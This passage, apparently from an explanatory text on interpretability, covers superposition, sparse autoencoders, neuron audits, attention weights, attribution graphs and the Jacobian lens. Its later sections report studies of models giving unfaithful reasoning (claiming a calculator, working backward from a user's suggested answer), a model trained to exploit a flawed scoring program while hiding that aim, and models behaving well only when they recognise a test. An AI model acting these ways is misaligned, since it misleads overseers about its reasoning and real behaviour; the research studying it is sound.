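In the three-feature example, neuron 1 changes with every feature, so anyone who studied it alone would find no single meaning. Superposition also implies that the combinations of features sharing a neuron are largely arbitrary. Features such as cat faces and the fronts of cars can share neurons because they seldom appear together, and they needn't be related in any other way.

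But a neuron with several meanings doesn't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that either can occur without the other. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the patterns are at right angles, so they don't interfere. Researchers would need further evidence to show that 4e:55 responded to cats and cars because InceptionV1 had more features than neurons.

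### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, one remedy is to work out their directions and study those in place of the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes the activations x of one layer, turns them into a longer list f in which most values are 0, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

Each column of the table D is the direction of one proposed feature, and f gives the strength of each. Researchers train W, b, D and c on many examples, without labels, to minimise:

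loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|f_i|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0. Without a limit on the length of each direction in D, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making f tiny and D huge, so we assume every direction has a length of 1.

The pattern for B is (−0.5, 0.87). Describing it neuron by neuron takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total, while a direction for B needs a single strength of 1. Both descriptions rebuild the pattern exactly, so with λ at 0.1 their losses are 0.137 and 0.1. Training therefore favours a separate direction for B.

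Bricken and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from their one-layer language model in this way. Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Some neurons in the network's early layers respond to curves at particular angles, with gaps between the angles. Her autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps. They also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings.

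Minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that the proposed features are the ones the network uses. If A and B always appeared together, their combined pattern would be (0.5, 0.87), which also has a length of 1. A single direction for the pair would add 0.1 to the loss and two separate directions would add 0.2, so the autoencoder would merge them, even if later layers used A for one purpose and B for another.

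In 2025, researchers tested sparse autoencoders in much the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps. They found that features extracted from language models with random weights can score about as well on common automated measures of interpretability as features from trained models. One possible reason is that text already contains sparse, overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves. Some features of trained models clearly reflect what the models learned, but a high average score isn't enough to show that.

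Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that even autoencoders that rebuild the activations accurately leave features with several meanings and cause errors in the model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues questioned whether an autoencoder was necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, they reported that a language model's computations could be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with an autoencoder's features.

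### A V shape

Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, had seen the photographs for neuron 4e:55 hundreds of times. When he finally spent a few seconds looking for one thing they might have in common, he saw a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

An explanation has to be tested on pictures other than the ones that suggested it. A preference for V shapes would lead us to expect the neuron to respond to a pool table, which "cats and cars" would not. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron does fire for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite it, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

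These examples are good evidence that the V matters, but not that it is all that matters. If a cat's face produced a much higher activation than a flame with the same outline, the neuron would still be partly a cat detector. A stricter test would round off the outline of one cat's face and leave the eyes, fur and whiskers unchanged. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The revised claim is about why the two share a neuron, which superposition was also meant to explain.

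The essay also gives evidence from InceptionV1, in which Cammarata and Olah had found a car feature in 2019 that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. If so, some later neuron should combine those dog neurons to recover the car feature, but Cammarata now reports that none does. The car feature was the only example they published, and he knows of no other.

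He also retrained the network with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He kept the network's size and training data the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader concepts. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds.

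This is a serious problem for the idea that the original network was hard to interpret because it had too few neurons, since the improved network had no more neurons than the original. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because it concerns one family of image classifiers and depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret. Other researchers can check that judgement because he has put the improved network online.

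His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one concept comes to detect related ones as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron.

*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in a code called Base64. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both. The neuron had seemed to have several meanings only because the observer couldn't read the text. But a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things, so an explanation of this kind needs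 to predict new cases, as the V-shape explanation did with the pool table.

### Counting the neurons with one job

The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The term "pole" comes from the design of these models. A neuron in one of them multiplies two quantities, g and u, after passing g through a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU:

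activation = SiLU(g) × u

If g is 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.93, so the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and about −7.9 when u is −2. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in two directions, and the audit counted each separately. This makes the result look better than a count of whole neurons would, because a neuron that tracked weddings in one direction and tax law in the other would count as two directions with one topic each.

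Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He regards the percentage as a rough indication of how readable a network is, and says he kept it partly because early readers wanted a number.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison, as thezvi points out. The figures come from different models and use different standards for success. Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison on GPT-2 XL, the 307,200-neuron model behind the 1.7% figure. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference from 1.7%. Better tools explain some of it and a looser definition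 may explain some of the rest, but the two percentages can't show how much each contributed.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about purpose. To Cammarata, "iy" and "do it yourself" belong together because one grew out of the other. But someone who used the label "iy" to predict when the neuron would fire would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself".

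### The companion paper and the first replies

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis. On 10 November, he and four colleagues published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it doesn't directly check the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B, but it replaces some of the judgement about what counts as one concept with tests of prediction.

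The researchers used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, then gave the description to another model. That model could use the description alone to distinguish passages that excited the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom resembles a neuron's subject. A description as broad as "American places" might pass the test for a neuron that responds to Colorado.

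In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the method could possibly repair. They also used the descriptions to write text that excited neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. This is the language equivalent of feature visualization, and it is good evidence that the descriptions capture what excites the neurons most.

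Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one function, or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some really are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second function for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado". As with 4e:55, it is an open question whether the neuron has two unrelated meanings or one that spread from a spelling.

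Their descriptions work best for strong activations, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute. For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations to 0 in the parts of the network they studied. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2 would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. The average increase is small, but errors on a few unusual inputs could still be large.

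The model contains many blocks of neurons called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, and one shared expert processes every token. The test left the shared expert untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, counting the shared expert. When all the neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

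Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what excites them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated meanings, but in both cases it adds the word "John". Neither collecting nor generating inputs that excite the neuron would reveal this directly.

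In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This supports Cammarata, but the measure is narrow because it would miss a neuron that added "cat" in one sentence and "car" in another.

By 28 November 2026, nobody had independently tested the 90% figure. inneratom-ai had promised to check it with a study that would label neurons, but had published only measurements of how many neurons models need. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the large AI companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs.

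### How opaque a network of readable neurons would be

If superposition is common, researchers cannot simply label the neurons. They must first train something like a sparse autoencoder and then study the approximation of the network it provides. They can't see anything the approximation leaves out, and even if the approximation's features score well for interpretability, they may not be the features the network uses.

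If Cammarata is right, researchers can supply the labels that a trained network lacks by studying its neurons directly. The network's size is still a problem. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading 286,000 labels for a single token, at one per second, would take more than three days. Cammarata expects that size will also help, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing.

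Even a correct label describes only what activates a neuron or what the neuron adds. To find out whether InceptionV1 relies on 4e:55 when it recognises a cat, researchers would have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the network's answer changes. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons have meanings related to the fact.

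Nanda worries most about combinations of neurons. He suggests in Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. There are about 41 billion possible pairs among 286,000 neurons, and even more groups of three.

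## What a language model relies on when it answers

Numbers called attention weights seem to show directly which words in a question led to a language model's answer, which labels for the model's neurons don't show. The model calculates these weights to set how much it draws on each word when it mixes information between words. Many researchers have displayed the weights as a heat map over a text and taken the most heavily weighted words as the reason for the output.

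### How attention mixes words

Each word t in a text has a list of activations, h_t. The network gives each word a score s_t, usually by comparing h_t with another list called the query, which may represent a question about the text. It converts the scores into weights α_t that add up to 1, using the same exponential formula by which an image classifier turns its scores into probabilities. It then takes a weighted average:

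h = Σ_t α_t·h_t

Suppose that a classifier of film reviews reads "what a waste" and gives the three words scores of 1, 0 and 2. Their weights are 24%, 9% and 67%, so a heat map would highlight "waste". To see whether that matters, let each word's activations be a single number, and let the average be the log odds that the review is favourable. The last two columns give the probability of "favourable", first with these weights and then with the weights of "a" and "waste" exchanged:

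| Network | "what" | "a" | "waste" | Original weights | Weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the words separate | 0 | 0 | −6 | 2% | 37% |
| Has already mixed the words | −4 | −4 | −4 | 2% | 2% |

In the second network, information from "waste" has already spread to the other words, so the weights have no effect on the answer. The network may still rely on "waste", because deleting that word could change all three numbers. But the weights alone can't show this, since any word could have received the largest weight.

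### Different weights, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) looked for this problem in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from each word to the next. Their networks read in both directions, so the activations for any word could contain information about all the others.

They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight. They compared this ranking with one based on gradients and another based on how much the output changed when they deleted each word. Their measure was Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Where the table gives a range, the two figures are averages for the two possible answers:

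| Task | Attention and gradient, recurrent network | Attention and deletion, recurrent network | Attention and gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, good or bad | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Online posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

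The simple network processes each word separately before averaging, and its attention weights agreed much better with the gradients, which fits the idea that mixing causes the disagreement. Gradients and deletions also have faults, and Jain and Wallace don't treat either as the correct answer. But on all but one of the tasks, those two rankings agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

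Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. For a negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the network gave a score of 0.01. A computer search found very different weights that highlighted "was", and the score was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every collection, sometimes even when one word had most of the weight.

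The clearest exception was hospital notes for patients with diabetes. A few words in those notes are strong evidence of the disease, and moving attention weight away from them changed the answer. Attention weights can strongly affect an output, but a reader can't tell from the heat map whether they do.

### The case for attention weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights were artificial. The part of the network that calculates the weights was trained with the rest, but Jain and Wallace bypassed it and searched for new weights separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought that a second explanation for an answer need not make the first false.

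The researchers first checked whether the networks needed attention. They retrained each one with equal weights for every word and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On the baseball and hockey posts, the score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, so changing the weights could have little effect there. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

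Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original answers while using different attention weights. Training minimised:

loss = difference in answers − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ pushes the imitator's attention weights further from the original's. This worked for several tasks, though it usually changed the answers more than expected from Jain and Wallace's search. On film reviews, one imitator had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its attention weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale where 0.693 means no overlap.

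Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various attention weights to a simple network that handles each word separately. If the weights pick out useful words, this network should do well. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
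| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator with different weights | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they were not arbitrary. They contained information about which words matter for the task, and the imitators' weights mostly did not. (On a fourth task, distinguishing two kinds of anaemia, the imitator's weights were just as useful.)

This is weaker evidence that the original network relied on the words it weighted heavily. The imitator for full film reviews was as accurate as the original even though its weights were poor guides for the simple network. It must have passed the useful information through its activations, and the original could have passed some of its information that way too. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should concern anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention. They defend the weights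 more firmly as plausible explanations, which is a lower standard.

Later work found that the answer varies with the task. According to *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method for training imitators failed to produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance until the network changed its answer. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients identified the important words better than attention weights alone. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original debate relied mainly on experiments rather than mathematical analysis.

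The original networks used attention once, just before the output. A modern language model is a transformer and uses attention in every layer, with many heads running in parallel. By the middle layers, the activations at one word's position also contain information from earlier words, so it is even harder to tell whether a large attention weight on that position is due to the word itself.

### A more readable copy of the model

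Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tried to follow the whole calculation instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a substitute for the model's neurons out of features that are easier to interpret. The substitute is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer of neurons will output instead of rebuilding the activations it received. In layer ℓ, it turns the model's activations x into feature strengths a, and then predicts the neurons' output y:

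a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ·x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ·a_1 + D_2→ℓ·a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. The researchers train the weight tables W and D with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. A feature can contribute to its own layer and to every later one, which shortens the chains a person has to follow.

Used by itself, the substitute is a rough copy. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the largest version chose the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore correct the copy and trace its steps:

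1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the output of its neurons.
2. Run the copy with the same attention weights, and add whatever correction makes each layer's output match the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to every later feature and to the answer. These contributions are the links of an "attribution graph".
4. Remove the features and links that contribute least.
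5. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

The link from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight between them:

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

If two features have activations of 2 and 3, and their weights to a third feature are 0.4 and −0.1, they contribute 0.8 and −0.3 to it, for a total of 0.5. The sum is exact because the attention weights and corrections stay fixed.

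The corrected copy always gives the same answer as the original on the prompt because the researchers add corrections that force it to. Suppose part of the original calculates x², and the copy calculates 2x instead. For x = 3, the original gives 9 and the copy gives 6, so the researchers add a correction of 3. If x changes to 2 and the correction stays at 3, the original gives 4 but the corrected copy gives 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by changing the original's activations.

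### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a copy with 30 million features. One prompt was "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completed with 95.

To label the features for addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature that responds whenever the second number ends in 9 appears as evenly spaced lines on the plot, while one that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band.

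The graph showed two main parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit. It contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare this step to looking up an entry in a memorised table.

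Together the two paths are enough to pick out 95, though neither could have done so alone. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. It is 3 away, and the next closest, 85, is 7 away.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", then added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same features as before, and the researchers concluded that the model had not described its method. Its account was partly right, since the graph included a step for 6 plus 9, but the graph showed the model using an estimate of the whole sum in place of the carried 1.

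Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors, so nothing required its explanation to match its method.

### Testing the graph

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also responded in texts with no written sum. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digit again comes from adding 9 and 6.

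The researchers used this prompt to test the feature in the original model. When they suppressed it, the model no longer predicted the right year. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit (9 + 9 = 18). This is strong evidence that the model relies on the lookup step in more than one setting. The experiment doesn't test the path that estimates the size of the sum.

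Another test used a question that takes two steps to answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph included features for Texas. The researchers replaced these with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to combine two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

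Some of the agreement between such experiments and the graphs is automatic. The software holds the altered activations in place up to a chosen layer, so direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which can contradict the graph.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also include corrections for the differences between the model and the simpler replacement used to study it, and nobody can interpret these corrections.

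The graphs also don't explain the attention weights. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", given its first letter. The graph shows information moving from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but not why the model drew on those words. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects the attention weights. A graph could therefore show almost no influence from a cue that is essential to the answer, if that cue works mainly by directing attention.

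### Written reasoning and a suggested answer

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. It can still leave out the cue that determined the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers describe this as a guess but acknowledge that the model may have done some work that their method missed.

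In the third problem, the next step after finding the same cosine was to multiply it by 5, but the user also claimed to have worked out the final answer and got 4. According to the graph, the model divided the suggested 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written solution presented the steps in the opposite order, from the cosine to the answer.

With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so a reader with a calculator might not have noticed anything wrong. The researchers therefore changed the suggested answer and ran the problem again. The model's reasoning consistently ended at whichever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer, although the model sometimes reconsidered its answer along the way. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 also made the model less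 likely to write 0.8.

Changing the suggestion directly tests whether the model relies on it, and anyone who can send prompts to the model can repeat the test. But if the answer stays the same, that shows only that this suggestion didn't matter. The written steps could still misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

The researchers chose these three examples with a clear idea of what they would find. The examples show that written reasoning can hide a decisive cue, but not how often it does.

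Training can also teach a model not to mention a cue. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that another team had trained to get high scores from a flawed scoring program. The model's training included invented reports about which features raised the program's scores, such as ending a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Further training penalised the model for mentioning these features, so researchers were unlikely to learn about them by asking it.

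The researchers found a feature for the preferences that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they gave the model the same questions without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and several related ones, the probability that the model would add the extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. The model evidently relied on information it had been given about the scoring program, even though it would not reveal this in its answers. But the researchers knew about the hidden aim before they began, so the case doesn't show that they could have discovered such an aim in an unfamiliar model.

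### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to find concepts that a model has represented internally but not written. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. This one records how a small change to each activation in layer ℓ would change each activation in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

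J_ℓ = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_ℓ

To read the activations h at some point in a text, researchers multiply h by J_ℓ and then by the model's output table, which turns activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

Averaging removes effects that are specific to one context. Suppose increasing one pattern of activation changes the score for "spider" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts. The average is 2, so the lens links the pattern to the word. If the changes are 6, −3 and −3, the average is 0 and the lens does not link them, although the pattern affected the score in all three contexts.

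For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activations. If the patterns are at right angles and have strengths of 3 and 0.5, the swap makes them 0.5 and 3 and changes nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

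They repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the animals worked about 17% of the network's depth earlier than exchanging the answers, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then its number of legs. If the "ant" pattern already contained some of the answer "6", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

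The researchers also tested whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the activations. They measured the model's full representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part made of lens patterns and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens patterns in later layers.

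### A concept can be present for one task and used for another

A word in the lens is not proof that the model relies on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and exchanged the pattern for the language's name with that of another language. The effect depended on what the model had to do:

| Task | Spanish pattern | Exchanged for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
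| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for all four tasks, but the exchange changed only the first two answers. The results were nearly the same across eight passages. The model evidently has another representation of the language that guides its grammar and that the lens doesn't capture. Researchers who studied only the first two tasks could have concluded that they had found the model's only representation of Spanish.

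A similar test used the number of characters in a line. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked for the number, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

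Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens patterns at every position, across a range of layers. The model could still classify the tone of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero with the strongest version of the treatment.

On school mathematics problems, removing the patterns did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have kept in its activations. This finding is some evidence that the model used the written steps, but the steps may not have mentioned everything it used, as the cosine problem shows.

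The lens has also sometimes shown words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When researchers removed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it hadn't before. In those cases, its good behaviour had depended partly on signs that the situation wasn't real, so its test score would have been a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

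### Limits of the lens

Each pattern in the lens corresponds to a single token, so the basic method misses concepts that take several tokens to write. Its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network. In the layers where it works best, about 25 patterns are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens leaves most of the model's activity unexplained, including whatever determines where it breaks a line.

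Exchanging patterns also works better for some concepts than others. The researchers tried 192 exchanges in which they used the same pattern for different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of them, or in 101 when the exchange was twice as strong. Countries gave the best results and number words some of the worst. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may have the wrong patterns for them.

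The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues compare the model with the brain only in function and take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, a commentary that repeats a small example on an open model, also concludes that the findings don't settle that question. Trying the lens on open models is also useful because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiments.

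*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, says it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are suitable or sufficient for the failures that ordinary testing handles badly. One risk it lists is false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding. It also cites recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and that experiments could disprove.

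The spider experiment meets the second requirement because it predicts a particular wrong answer. For Sonnet 4.5, the prediction failed on 30% of the prompts. Those failures are hard to interpret, since the model may have reached the answer by another route, or the lens may have identified the wrong pattern.
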